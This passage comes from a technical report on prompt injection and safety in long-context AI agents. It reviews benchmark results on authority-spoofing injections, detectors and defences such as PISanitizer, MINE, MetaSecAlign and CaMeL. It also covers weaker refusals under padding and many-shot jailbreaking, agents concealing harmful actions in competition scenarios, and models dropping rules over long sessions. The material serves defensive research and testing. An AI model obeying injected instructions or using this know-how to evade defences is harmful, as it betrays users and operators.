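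| Model and attack | Paper review | Résumé screening | Email summary | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no attack | 1% | 5% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1, combined older attacks | 60% | 29% | 2% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1, authority spoofing | 79% | 98% | 68% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no attack | 3% | 7% | 0% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, combined older attacks | 100% | 100% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, authority spoofing | 100% | 100% | 70% | 87% |

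The rows without an attack are the baseline for the others. GPT-4.1 approves 27% of the code changes without an attack, so the combined attack adds only 14 percentage points. Success rates also varied greatly by attack. On GPT-4.1's email summaries, the older tricks almost never worked, while authority spoofing worked two times in three.

In the paper-review task, however, the authority-spoofing message gives an order and also makes false claims about the paper's merits. A model that believes those claims might raise its score without following the order, as a human reviewer might. Some of these successes may therefore result from deception, which defences against injected instructions aren't designed to prevent.

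Liu and colleagues later tested newer models and found that authority spoofing succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6, averaged over the four tasks, and 98% of the time on Qwen3.5-9B. Without an attack, the rates were 8% and 10%. The attack succeeded somewhat less often on GPT-5.6 than on GPT-4o (79%) and GPT-4.1 (83%), but it still worked in most cases. The benchmark's published results include no Claude or Gemini models.

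The researchers also moved the injection around within the document, using Llama-3.1-8B:

| Position of the injection | Paper review | Résumé screening | Email summary | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the beginning | 92% | 100% | 62% | 53% |
| In the middle | 100% | 100% | 71% | 85% |
| Near the end | 100% | 100% | 70% | 87% |

With only 100 cases, the code-review difference is the only one that is large compared with the uncertainty. An injection in the middle worked about as well as one at the end, so placing it deep in a long document gave no protection. The positions also fell in different kinds of text. In a résumé, for example, they were the education section, the work history and the footer, which a model may treat differently regardless of their distance from the end.

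### The same attack at different lengths

These results show that injections work in long documents, but not whether they work better there than in short ones. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept the paper, the attack and the model the same, and gave the model the abstract alone, the abstract with two other sections, or the full paper.

| Protection | Abstract | Abstract and two sections | Full paper |
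|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| Task repeated after the document | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| SecInfer (compares several answers) | 92% | 93% | 91% |
| PromptLocate (removes suspected injections) | 13% | 19% | 45% |
| MetaSecAlign 8B (trained to ignore instructions in data) | 0% | 2% | 78% |

Without a defence, attack success rose from 92% to 98%, which is within the margin of error, but it had little room to rise. The two defences that worked on the abstract became much weaker with the full paper. MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, stopped every attack in the shortest prompts but failed in most of the longest.

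The size of that change is less certain than its direction. For every defence, the figure in the full-paper row equals the average over all four tasks that the researchers report elsewhere, so the row may include résumés, emails and code, which the shorter versions did not contain. For paper review alone, they report 100% against MetaSecAlign 8B and 56% against PromptLocate. If the row does mix tasks, the true increase on papers was larger than the table shows. The test also covered only three lengths, so it can't show where between a few sections and a whole paper the trained defence breaks down.

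The paper names Llama-3.1-8B as the undefended model in its defence tests, but the undefended figures match its results for Qwen3-8B. Compared with the Llama figures, MetaSecAlign 8B cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 40% on emails and from 87% to 71% on code, but made no difference on papers or résumés. On the real résumés, the attack succeeded more often against MetaSecAlign 8B (100%) than without a defence (42%).

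Liu and colleagues also compare their benchmark with three older ones that use short prompts. MetaSecAlign 8B and SecInfer each let through at most 1% of attacks on the older benchmarks, but on LongPIBench MetaSecAlign 8B let through 78% and SecInfer 91%. This is weaker evidence about length than it seems, because SecInfer already failed 92% of the time on a single abstract, so something other than length must explain most of its gap. The explanation may be a difference in attacks. The paper says the comparison uses the combined older attack on all the benchmarks, but the LongPIBench figures are the ones it gives for authority spoofing.

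The effects of more documents and a weaker defence multiply. Suppose each injection has a 2% chance of succeeding against a defended agent in short contexts and a 78% chance in long ones, and one document in 1,000 is contaminated, as before. The risk of a successful injection is 0.02% with ten documents and about 32% with 500, a 1,600-fold increase. The extra documents alone raise the risk about 50-fold, to 1%, and the weaker defence raises it about another 32-fold. The real effect of the weaker defence could be very different, because the experiment lengthened one document instead of adding many.

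### A second paired test

A test with more cases had similar results. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) took 694 questions, each with a short passage that contained the answer and an injection. They had a model expand each passage to about 4,000 words on the same topic without giving away the answer. Every question appears with both the short and the long passage, so differences between the questions can't explain a change in results.

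Without a defence, the average success rate of five fixed attacks went from 87.2% to 87.4% on Llama-3.2-3B, from 70.5% to 75.5% on Llama-3.1-70B, and from 76.5% to 73.5% on Qwen3-30B. These models had more room to get worse than those in the abstract test, but they got only slightly worse on average.

Two defences that warn the model about instructions in the data were much weaker in the long version than in the short one. Attack success rose from 43% to 81% with a warning placed before the passage, and from 51% to 80% with the other defence. Repeating the user's question after the passage held up better. With this defence, attack success fell from 29% to 25% on Llama-3.1-70B and also fell slightly on the other two models.

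That advantage disappeared when Phan and colleagues tested an attack designed to defeat their own defence, MINE, which passes on only the sentences most relevant to the question. The attack plants two passages on the document's own topic at opposite ends of the text. The results are for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Protection | Short passage | Long passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99% |
| Warning before the passage | 61% | 98% |
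| Question repeated after the passage | 16% | 40% |
| MINE | 5% | 23% |

Here every defence let more attacks through in the longer text. A defence that seems unaffected by length when tested on a fixed set of attacks may therefore still weaken in longer text when the attacker knows about the defence. The long passages were only about 4,000 words, a small fraction of what an agent may read in a session, and all three models were open. The researchers work for Qualcomm and were promoting their own defence, but their results for undefended models don't depend on it.

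### Agents and leading commercial models

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in attacking AI agents, together with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, gave no sign of it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

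If one document in 1,000 is contaminated and a model is given 500 documents, those rates would give a risk of about 0.25% and 4.2%. Neither figure is a forecast, because the attempts behind the rates differed from real attacks. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing the injection, which real attackers usually can't, but many of their attempts were experiments that a serious attacker would have discarded. When the organisers reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, the attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B. A skilled attacker who reuses attacks that have already worked would therefore succeed more often than the average participant did.

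The competition's results don't show how context length affects prompt injection, because nobody ran the same scenario with more or less text. Each of the 41 scenarios had a fixed conversation with a single injection point in its last part. The models also date from 2025.

*AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended agent tasks, found that injections against GPT-4o succeeded most often in tasks of about six steps and less often in shorter and longer ones. But the tasks with more steps were also harder. The agent completed all of the two-step tasks but only 23.6% of those with more than ten steps. An agent that can't finish the user's task may also fail to finish the attacker's, so the decline after six steps doesn't show that a longer context makes an agent safer.

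The evidence that length weakens defences therefore comes mainly from single documents and small open models. Operators of agents built on leading commercial models can estimate their exposure from the calculation above, but would have to measure how often injections succeed at their agent's usual context length.

### Refusals in long prompts

A long context may also make a model less likely to refuse a user's harmful requests. In 2024, Cem Anil and colleagues showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that filling a long prompt with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests could weaken a model's refusals. More recent work has tested whether length weakens refusals without such examples.

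Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave agents harmful tasks from a benchmark called AgentHarm and added up to 200,000 random tokens after the task. The four models reacted in different ways:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks without padding and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens.
- Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without padding. The paper's abstract gives about 10% for 200,000 tokens, but its results section describes the rate as half the original, which would be about 40%.
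- GPT-5 refused very often at every length up to 150,000 tokens, the longest it could handle in the test.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate padding, then more often close to its maximum length.

Grok 4 Fast refused less often as the context grew, but it also lost the ability to do the tasks, and its score on harmless versions fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks halved, from 80% to 40%, while its score on harmful ones fell to a third. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. A model that can't find the task among random tokens may decline to continue, and the judge would count that as a refusal. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how well the model does harmless tasks of the same length.

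Some agents refused only after calling one or more tools, when they may already have done some of the harm. The share of these late refusals grew with context length, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

Random tokens are an extreme kind of padding, and ordinary prose did less damage to GPT-4.1-nano. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result for 15 models in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*. As a control, they inserted 100 openly harmful requests into contexts of different lengths, followed by a neutral question. The models responded safely to all the requests with no added text, to 96% at 16,000 tokens and to 95% at 64,000. Eleven of the 15 models stayed at 96% or higher. Gemini 3 Flash was the clear exception, falling from 100% to 72% at 16,000 tokens and 55% at 64,000.

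Models did much worse when they had to infer a harmful aim from separate passages, but most of that drop also appeared in short prompts. For openly harmful requests, length alone no longer seems to weaken refusals much in most recent models, at least up to 64,000 tokens. Fu and colleagues did not repeat Anil's experiment, so their control doesn't show how current models respond to a long series of bad examples.

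### Rules in long sessions

Operators also rely on models to keep following instructions that appeared much earlier. The email agent, for example, might be told to ask before it sends anything and never to forward messages outside the company. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether models follow such rules less as a session goes on, using 4,416 simulated debugging sessions with 12 models. Early in each session, the model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report.

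Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time, but it followed the rule against bullet points in only 73% of sessions at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the same rule fell from 60% to 10%. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly every rule at every length, so the decline is not inevitable.

Gamage's detailed results only partly support the paper's conclusion that prohibitions fade while requirements hold. At turn 25, Mistral still obeyed the bans on headings, the first person and the word "however" at least 87% of the time. Its compliance fell much further on the bans on bullet points and code blocks, which are natural in a long technical report. Qwen often failed to add a required closing tag, even early on. The strength of the habit that a rule opposes may matter more than whether the rule is a prohibition.

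A model's earlier mistakes could also contribute to later ones, because each reply with bullet points stays in the context as an example. The rules also came from a file, which a model may treat as less binding than a system prompt. No one in the study tried to make the model break a security rule, so a ban on forwarding email might hold for a longer or shorter time than a ban on bullet points. The results do show that a check on visible requirements can miss a broken rule, since Mistral's replies had the right incident number but broke another rule.

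Gamage also tried to separate the effect of length from that of content. Some sessions included definitions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, these were compared with neutral definitions of similar length. The tool definitions raised the share of sessions with a broken rule by about 13 percentage points on Gemini and 7 on Llama. Gamage calculates that the neutral definitions account for 38% of the increase on Gemini and none of it on Llama. But with 180 sessions in each condition, the margins of error are roughly 10 points for Gemini and 9 for Llama. The Llama increase could therefore be due to chance, so dividing it into causes is not meaningful.

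### Why length might weaken a defence

One explanation is attention dilution, as in the previous section. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failure of existing defences in long contexts to the tiny share of the text that an injection occupies. This makes good sense for a detector, which has to find a few suspicious words among thousands.

The dilution explanation works less well for a model that reads both the operator's instructions and the injection. In a single attention operation, the ratio between the weights of two tokens depends only on their own scores, so adding neutral text shrinks the operator's share and the attacker's by the same factor. If a system prompt receives 20% of the attention and an injection 10%, enough padding to cut the first to 10% also cuts the second to 5%. This is consistent with the results for undefended models, whose behaviour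 hardly changed with length. Dilution would help the attacker only if the defence needed more attention than the injection does, for instance because it stops working once its share falls below some level. None of these studies measured how much attention either one needs.

The effect of length depends on where an instruction appears in the prompt. As the document grows, an instruction at the top gets further from the answer, while one after the document stays close to it. In the test by Phan and colleagues, a warning before the passage lost most of its effect with length, but a question repeated after the passage did not, as long as the attacks were fixed. The agents in Hadeliya and colleagues' study also performed better when the padding came before the task than when it came between the task and the answer. Injections into code worked better in the middle or at the end than at the beginning.

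Position can't be the whole explanation, though. LongPIBench's length test repeated the task after the document, but this failed at least 90% of the time, even when the document was only an abstract. The strength of the attack and the model's training evidently mattered more than the favourable position.

Training may best explain why defences such as MetaSecAlign 8B fail on long inputs. A model that learned to ignore injected instructions mainly from short examples may not ignore them in a document twenty times as long. Injection success rates of 0%, 2% and then 78% are more consistent with a model meeting lengths it wasn't trained on than with a gradual loss of attention. The large differences between models also suggest that training matters. At lengths well within their context windows, Gemma 4 31B kept to its rules while Gemini 3 Flash lost many of its refusals. But this evidence is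 indirect. A direct test would train the same model on long documents containing injected instructions and check whether the defence then held.

A laboratory experiment suggests how a defence can fail partway through an agent's work. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) describes how editing a Qwen model's internal state at a single position made it less likely to follow an injection. With the edit at a late layer, attacks succeeded about 25% of the time in runs at their first step but 84% of the time in those at their third step or later. Extending the edit to the whole tool result cut the overall success rate from 54% to 32%. The model may have picked up the instruction again from tokens that the narrower edit missed, though the researchers did not identify which parts of the network were responsible.

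Liu and colleagues say that their results can't separate the effect of dilution from that of position. A simple extension could do so by adding the same neutral text before the trusted instructions, between those instructions and the injection, or after the injection. The total length, and so the dilution, would be the same in each version, and only the distances would differ. If the attack succeeded equally often in all three versions, and more often than without the extra text, position would be an unlikely cause. An operator can run the same comparison on an agent with harmless test instructions, which would also show where in the prompt the operator's own rules work best.

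## Protecting long inputs from injected instructions

Some defences check or clean a document before the model reads it, some change how the model treats what it reads, and some restrict what an agent can do afterwards. Defences that must find an injected instruction, or outweigh it, tend to weaken as the text gets longer. Limits on an agent's actions mostly remain effective, but they don't protect against every kind of attack.

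### Detecting contaminated documents

A detector checks each document before the model processes it and blocks any that seem to contain an injection. Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors on the long documents of LongPIBench, using the authority-spoofing attack. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

| Detector | What it examines | Clean documents flagged | Contaminated documents missed |
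|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-based classifier | The text | 0% | 100% |
| Embedding classifier | A vector representing the text | 0% | 100% |
| DistilBERT-based classifier | The text | 100% | 0% |
| Known-answer detection | Whether a model still obeys a test instruction | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | The same, with a specially trained model | 83% | 4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | The text | 71% | 1% |
| Attention Tracker | Where a model's attention goes | 36% | 11% |
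| Prompt Guard | The text | 1% | 60% |
| PIShield | A model's internal state | 0% | 44% |

The first four are useless at this length because they give the same verdict on every document. Length alone could cause this in known-answer detection, which gives a model a simple instruction, adds the document, and raises an alarm if the model fails to carry out the instruction. A small model may lose track of the instruction after thousands of words of harmless text, and the detector would treat that as an attack.

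PIShield is the most usable of the nine. It flagged none of the 400 clean documents, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.7%, and it caught more than half of the contaminated ones. But it missed 85% of the contaminated emails, so it can only be one layer of protection.

Liu and colleagues used shortened papers to test other kinds of defence but not detectors, so these results don't show how much the detectors weakened with length. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested some of the detectors on both short and long tasks in *PIArena*, a platform for comparing defences. On four sets of short passages, Prompt Guard cut the success rate of a fixed attack from at least 94% to at most 3%. On long government reports, it cut the rate only from 89% to 83%. DataSentinel failed on clean text instead. It hardly affected scores on short passages, but on a task with 30 Wikipedia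 paragraphs, the score fell from 100% to 8%. The tasks differ in more than length, but both changes are very large.

### Why segments cause false alarms

One way to screen a long document for injected instructions is to split it into segments, check each one, and flag the document if any segment looks suspicious. Liu and colleagues tried this with different segment sizes. Shorter segments made most detectors miss fewer injections but flag more clean documents, and no size gave a good balance.

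Longer documents trigger more false alarms when a detector checks each segment separately. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of clean segments, and its errors are independent, it flags a clean document of *m* segments with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per segment, it flags 9.6% of clean documents with 10 segments and 63% of those with 100. To flag only 1% of clean 100-segment documents, it would need a rate of about 0.01% per segment.

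Suppose one document in 1,000 contains an injection, as in the previous section, and the detector catches 90% of contaminated segments. Among 10,000 documents of 100 segments each, it would flag nearly all of the 10 contaminated documents and about 6,300 clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 660 would contain an injection. In practice, false alarms often cluster. A manual full of commands might trigger many and an ordinary letter none, so fewer clean documents would be flagged.

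Deleting only the flagged segments does less damage than blocking the whole document. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean segments, a clean document of 100 segments loses one on average, and a question that depends on one segment has a 1% chance of losing it, however long the document is. But *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can act on an instruction spread over several places, so a detector that checks each segment separately may not flag any of them.

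### Finding and deleting the instruction

PISanitizer, which Geng and colleagues published in November 2025, was made for long inputs. It looks for text that a model would obey, in four steps:

1. A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, receives the document and an order to do whatever the document says. It produces only one token of its answer.
2. The program measures how much attention that token paid to each token in the document. It averages the attention heads in each layer and keeps the highest layer's value.
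3. It smooths these values, groups nearby peaks, and deletes the strongest group if its peak exceeds a fixed threshold.
4. It repeats the process until it finds nothing more to delete, up to five times. Only then does the main model receive the document.

The more effectively an injected instruction makes a model obey, the more attention it should attract in the first step, which makes it easier for the method to find. The main model can be a closed commercial one, since the method only needs access to the small model's attention.

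Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on six tasks with prompts of about 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. A combination of older attacks succeeded 27% to 97% of the time without protection and at most 1% of the time with it. On documents without injected instructions, PISanitizer deleted an average of 0.81 tokens and left the scores unchanged. Sanitizing a document took about 1.8 seconds on one GPU. PromptLocate, an earlier method that has to classify many separate segments, took more than ten minutes per document.

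Each pass is a full prefill, so it takes longer as the input grows. By the earlier estimate for the same model, a pass over 100,000 tokens would take at least 11 seconds. An injected instruction could also go undetected in much longer texts. If the additional text dilutes the attention on the instruction, its peak may fall below the fixed threshold, but the published tests don't cover such lengths.

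A larger problem is that many documents contain instructions the agent needs. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, PISanitizer lowered GPT-4o's task success from 82% to 71% when there was no attack. Of the 13 cases it affected, 11 contained legitimate instructions, such as a request to pay a bill into a particular account. But when there was an attack, PISanitizer reduced attack success from 48% to 3% and raised task success from 40% to 67%.

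The tests in the original PISanitizer paper greatly overstated the method's protection against an attacker who can try an injection repeatedly. In those tests, attacks that took account of PISanitizer succeeded at most 4% of the time. In *PIArena*, several of the same researchers used an automated attacker that revises its text after seeing how the defence responds. This attacker succeeded 86% of the time, averaged over 13 sets of tasks, compared with 4% for a fixed attack.

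### Keeping only what the question needs

MINE, the defence that Phan and colleagues propose, doesn't look for attacks. It keeps the passages that best fit the user's question, and an injection drops out if it is about something else. The method first splits the text into spans of at least 50 characters, usually a sentence or two. A small model turns the question and each span into vectors. MINE then gives every span an equal weight and adjusts the weights over 20 steps to increase this score:

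score = −½ · ln(1 − *s*²) − 0.4 · *v*

Here *s* is the cosine similarity between the question and the weighted average of the spans, and *v* measures how widely the spans scatter around that average. Raising *s* from 0.6 to 0.8 more than doubles the first term. The second term penalises spans that have little in common with the rest. Finally, MINE keeps the 5 highest-weighted spans from a short text or the 40 highest-weighted from a long one, puts the most relevant first, and prompts the main model to answer only from them.

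The paired test of short and long passages in the previous section also measured how often the model answered correctly. The table gives averages over five fixed attacks on Llama-3.1-70B.

| Protection | Correct, short | Correct, long | Attack success, short | Attack success, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 70% | 76% |
| Question repeated after the passage | 68% | 70% | 29% | 25% |
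| RAGDefender (removes unusual passages) | 37% | 23% | 52% | 81% |
| MELON (compares a run without the user's task) | 30% | 23% | 14% | 11% |
| INDIRECT-PIA (trained to find and remove injections) | 69% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| MINE | 92% | 89% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

MELON and INDIRECT-PIA show why a defence can't be judged by attack success alone. INDIRECT-PIA stopped every attack, but under one that imitates a natural conversation, the model answered only 4% of the short questions and 20% of the long ones correctly, evidently because the defence also removed much of the useful text.

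MINE barely weakened with length in this test, but the test suits it well. Every question has its answer in a single span, as a request to find the landlord's proposed date would, and the instructions in the fixed attacks are usually unrelated to the question. Summarising a contract or reviewing a paper is different because the model needs far more than 40 spans. The splitter also assumes ordinary prose, so it may handle code and tables badly.

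Much of the benefit comes from sending less text. Keeping only the five spans most similar to the question, without MINE's weighting, cut attack success on the short passages from 70% to 8%, and 84% of answers were correct. MINE may therefore help less than it does in the table if an application already searches its documents well.

On clean short passages, MINE lowered the share of correct answers only from 92.5% to 92.2%. Phan and colleagues don't report the same comparison for clean long passages. MINE took 0.78 seconds per question on clean long passages, compared with 1.13 seconds when the question is repeated after the passage, because the main model has less text to process.

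An attacker who knows how MINE works succeeds more often, as the previous section showed, and also lowers the share of correct answers. On the long passages, that share fell to 65% with MINE, compared with 59% when the question was repeated after the passage and 23% with INDIRECT-PIA, though INDIRECT-PIA still blocked every attack.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train the model itself to obey some sources over others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, ranks the system prompt above the user, and the user above text from a tool or a document. The training examples contain conflicts between these sources, and the training rewards answers that follow the higher-ranking one.

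MetaSecAlign learns from pairs of answers to a contaminated prompt, one that does the user's task and one that follows the injection. Training adjusts the weights to make the first more likely relative to the second. This adds no tokens to a request but requires access to the weights, so customers of a closed model depend on its developer to do it.

Training a model to resist injected instructions can make it less useful. In the tests for PISanitizer, MetaSecAlign scored 24% on code completion and 23% on questions about research papers, while the Llama model it was based on scored 42% and 32%. On the other four tasks, MetaSecAlign lost at most 2 points. But training gave better protection in *PIArena*, where adaptive attacks succeeded 21% of the time against SecAlign++, a related model, and 86% of the time against PISanitizer.

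Developers of commercial models use such training too, but it hasn't solved the problem. In *PIArena*'s short passages, GPT-4o-mini, one of the first models trained this way, followed 76% of plain injections, GPT-5 followed 70%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 31%. All three models are now old, and there are newer training datasets, such as *IH-Challenge* (2026), which is for frontier models.

MetaSecAlign's failures on full papers suggest that such training may not carry over from short examples to long inputs. The two instructions are close together in a short example, so the model mainly has to choose between them, but in a long session it also has to retrieve the first one from much earlier in the input.

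Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, separated these two problems. They told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English and later had the user ask for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one harmless exchange and never after eight. Yet when asked directly, it almost always recognised that the user's request conflicted with its instructions.

They also tested 541 conflicts over formatting and wording, and read the models' reasoning. With no exchanges in between, Qwen3.6-35B's reasoning mostly mentioned the rule but gave it the wrong priority. After eight exchanges, it more often failed to mention the rule. More training on choosing between two visible instructions might not fix that. The evidence is indirect, because the conflicts were between the system prompt and the user, and nobody varied the length of the training examples.

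The finding suggests adding a separate step in which the model checks itself. In one version, a second run of the model looks for conflicts while the first run writes the answer, and the program restarts the answer with a warning if it finds one. This added 17% to the median delay on harmless requests. In another version, the model reviews its finished draft, which added 48% but reduced violations of formatting and wording rules by 81% to 99% in the three models tested. Both versions can reuse the cached prompt, so reading 50,000 tokens again costs about one cent with Claude Fable 5.2. Attackers who adapted still often succeeded, although the check for conflicts cut their success by 56% on Gemma 4 31B and 45% on GPT-5.3.

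### Limiting what an agent can do

None of these defences guarantees that the model will ignore an injection, so a safer design limits the harm the model can do if it obeys one. The simplest way is to remove tools the task doesn't need. An agent that can search an inbox but not send anything cannot forward emails to a stranger, however many it reads. Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) points out that data theft requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, so removing any one of the three prevents it.

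Many tasks need all three, including the request to answer the landlord. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), handles such tasks by separating the planning from the untrusted text. For the landlord request, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes a short program that finds the landlord's email, extracts the date, checks the calendar and sends a reply.
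2. A second model reads the email. It has no tools and can only return a value in the form the program asks for, in this case a date.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against a policy. The policy might allow a reply to the landlord's known address but require the user's approval for any address that came from the text of an email.

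Because the planning model never reads the emails, nothing in them can add a step to the program. The policy also controls where data can go. These protections don't depend on a model recognising an attack, so they hold at any input length, provided the software and the policy are correct.

The second model can still make mistakes, and it has more chances to make them when inputs are longer. An injection might make it return the wrong date, and the agent would then accept the wrong inspection. Similarly, an agent that summarises a report may produce a biased summary without breaking any rule about tools. Most attacks in LongPIBench are of this kind, since the attacker wants a high score for a paper or a favourable verdict on a candidate. Geng and colleagues also object that policy-based defences don't suit tasks such as answering questions and summarising, and that accurate policies are hard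 to write.

Some attacks contain only false information and no instructions. When Geng and colleagues planted false answers in retrieved passages, the attack succeeded 81% of the time without protection, 67% with PISanitizer and 58% with SecAlign++. Preventing this requires checking facts against other sources, which none of these defences do.

CaMeL also makes an agent less useful. An agent using it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. At that rate, the landlord request would use about 350,000 input tokens instead of 125,000. CaMeL has particular trouble with requests such as "do what the checklist in this email says", because the plan then depends on text that the planning model must not see.

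Asking the user to confirm risky actions is cheaper and works with any agent. In the earlier example, 500 outside documents gave a 9.5% chance of a successful injection. If users mistakenly approve one bad action in ten, that chance falls to about 1%. The remaining risk still grows with the number of documents, and people who see too many requests may stop reading them. The confirmation should show the actual recipient and message, because an injection could also affect how the agent describes the action. It also makes sense to keep these limits for the whole session, since an injected instruction can survive compaction and take effect much later.

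### Testing a defence at the length it will face

Published tests rarely use the same documents, model and input length as a given application, so its operator needs its own test. Each test case is a pair of documents that are identical except that one contains an injected instruction. The test should run in an isolated copy of the application that cannot send real messages or payments.

1. Collect about 300 real documents or agent sessions at the lengths the application handles, including some of the longest. Include some that contain legitimate instructions, such as invoices and checklists.
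2. Make a contaminated copy of each by adding a harmless test instruction whose effect is easy to recognise. Use several published types of attack, and vary the position among the beginning, middle and end.
3. Make a short version of each pair that keeps the passages the task needs and, in the contaminated copy, the same injection. Comparing the two lengths shows whether the defence weakens.
4. Run every version with and without the defence, using the model and settings of the real application.
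5. For a detector, report the share of clean documents it flags and the share of contaminated ones it misses. For every defence, report task success on clean and contaminated documents, attack success, added delay and added tokens.
6. Choose any thresholds on a separate set of documents, so that the results don't look better than they are.

The clean runs also show how often the attacker's goal occurs by chance, which is the baseline for attack success. A blocked document should count as a failed task, because otherwise a detector that blocks everything would look perfect.

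Running the 300 long pairs once with 50,000-token documents uses 30 million input tokens, which costs $120 at Fable 5.2's batch rate. If none of 300 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. If one document in 1,000 is contaminated and the agent reads 500 per request, a 1% success rate means a risk of about 0.5% per request. An operator who needs a lower figure has to test more cases or restrict the agent's actions.

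That figure applies only to the attacks in the test. The results for PISanitizer and MINE show how much worse a defence can do when the attacker knows about it, so someone who understands the defence should also try to defeat it. Allowing a fixed number of attempts per document, such as ten, makes the results comparable between defences and between short and long versions of a document.

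## Choosing a way to shorten the context

The safest way to shorten a context is to keep unneeded text out from the start, because the agent loses nothing it has already used. Deleting text the agent has finished with is riskier. Rewriting it is riskier still, because a summary can leave out a detail without anyone noticing. The table lists nine methods in roughly the order a careful operator would try them. "All four" in the last column means cost, delay, accuracy and exposure to untrusted content.

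| Method | What leaves the context | How the agent gets it back | What improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading less | Files and conversations the task doesn't need | Opens them | All four |
| Retrieval | All but the best-matching passages | Searches again | All four, if the search is good |
| Tools on demand | Definitions of unused tools | Searches the list of tools | Cost, delay and accuracy |
| Output limits | Unneeded rows, fields and pages | Calls the tool again | All four |
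| Tool-result clearing | Old tool results | Calls the tool again, if the source still exists | Exposure, often accuracy, and cost and delay in long sessions |
| Compaction | The wording of older turns | Only from a saved copy | Cost and delay in long sessions, and room to continue |
| Notes in files | Whatever the agent has written down | Reads the file | Accuracy in long tasks |
| Delegated reading | Whole documents | Asks the reader again | The main model's exposure, and cost if the reader is cheap |
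| Learned compression | Single words or tokens | Only from the original text | Cost and delay for text the model reads once |

### Loading and retrieving less

An operator can find most of the waste by counting the tokens in each part of a typical request and asking what the task would lose without that part. In the landlord example, the morning's conversation takes 9,000 tokens and is unrelated to the inspection. Starting a new session for the new request removes that conversation, including the 5,000-token web page that an outsider wrote.

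Other tasks need only a small part of a large collection. In retrieval, a program splits the documents into passages and stores a vector or a list of words for each one. It then compares these entries with the question and puts only the best-matching passages in the prompt.

Retrieval makes answers more accurate only if the search finds the right passages often enough. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a paired test, that a model answers 85% of questions correctly when it gets just the relevant passages and 77% when it gets everything. If it always fails when the search misses those passages, retrieval improves accuracy only if the search succeeds for more than 77/85 of the questions, or about 91%.

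Zhuowan Li and colleagues compared sending a model the full text with sending only retrieved passages in *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024). Full texts gave better answers on average, but the model gave the same answer either way to over 60% of the questions. The researchers therefore tried the passages first and sent the full text only when the model replied that the passages weren't enough. Accuracy stayed close to what it was when they always sent the full text, and the cost fell by 65% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 39% for GPT-4o.

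Current models read long texts more accurately than those older ones, and cached text is much cheaper, so retrieval now helps less when many requests share a document. Retrieval is still the better choice for collections that don't fit in the window and for text the model would read only once.

### Loading tool definitions on demand

Tool definitions are often easy to cut, because most tasks use only a few tools. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* estimates that the definitions for a typical set of five connected services take up about 55,000 tokens. With tool search, the developer marks most tools as deferred, and the context starts with only a search tool and the few tools the model uses constantly. When the model needs another tool, it searches the names and descriptions. The provider then adds the full definitions of the matches, up to five by default, to the conversation. The start of the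 prompt doesn't change, so it stays in the cache.

Anthropic recommends tool search for agents with ten or more tools or over 10,000 tokens of tool definitions. Models also choose tools less accurately when they have more than 30 to 50 available. In Anthropic's tests of its own feature, reported in *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, tool search raised scores on tasks with large tool libraries from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The newer model gained much less, so current models may benefit even less.

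The model can still find and call a deferred tool, so deferring a tool is not a security measure. Longer definitions can improve accuracy, so shortening them isn't always better. In the same set of tests, adding sample calls to the definitions raised accuracy on complicated inputs from 72% to 90%.

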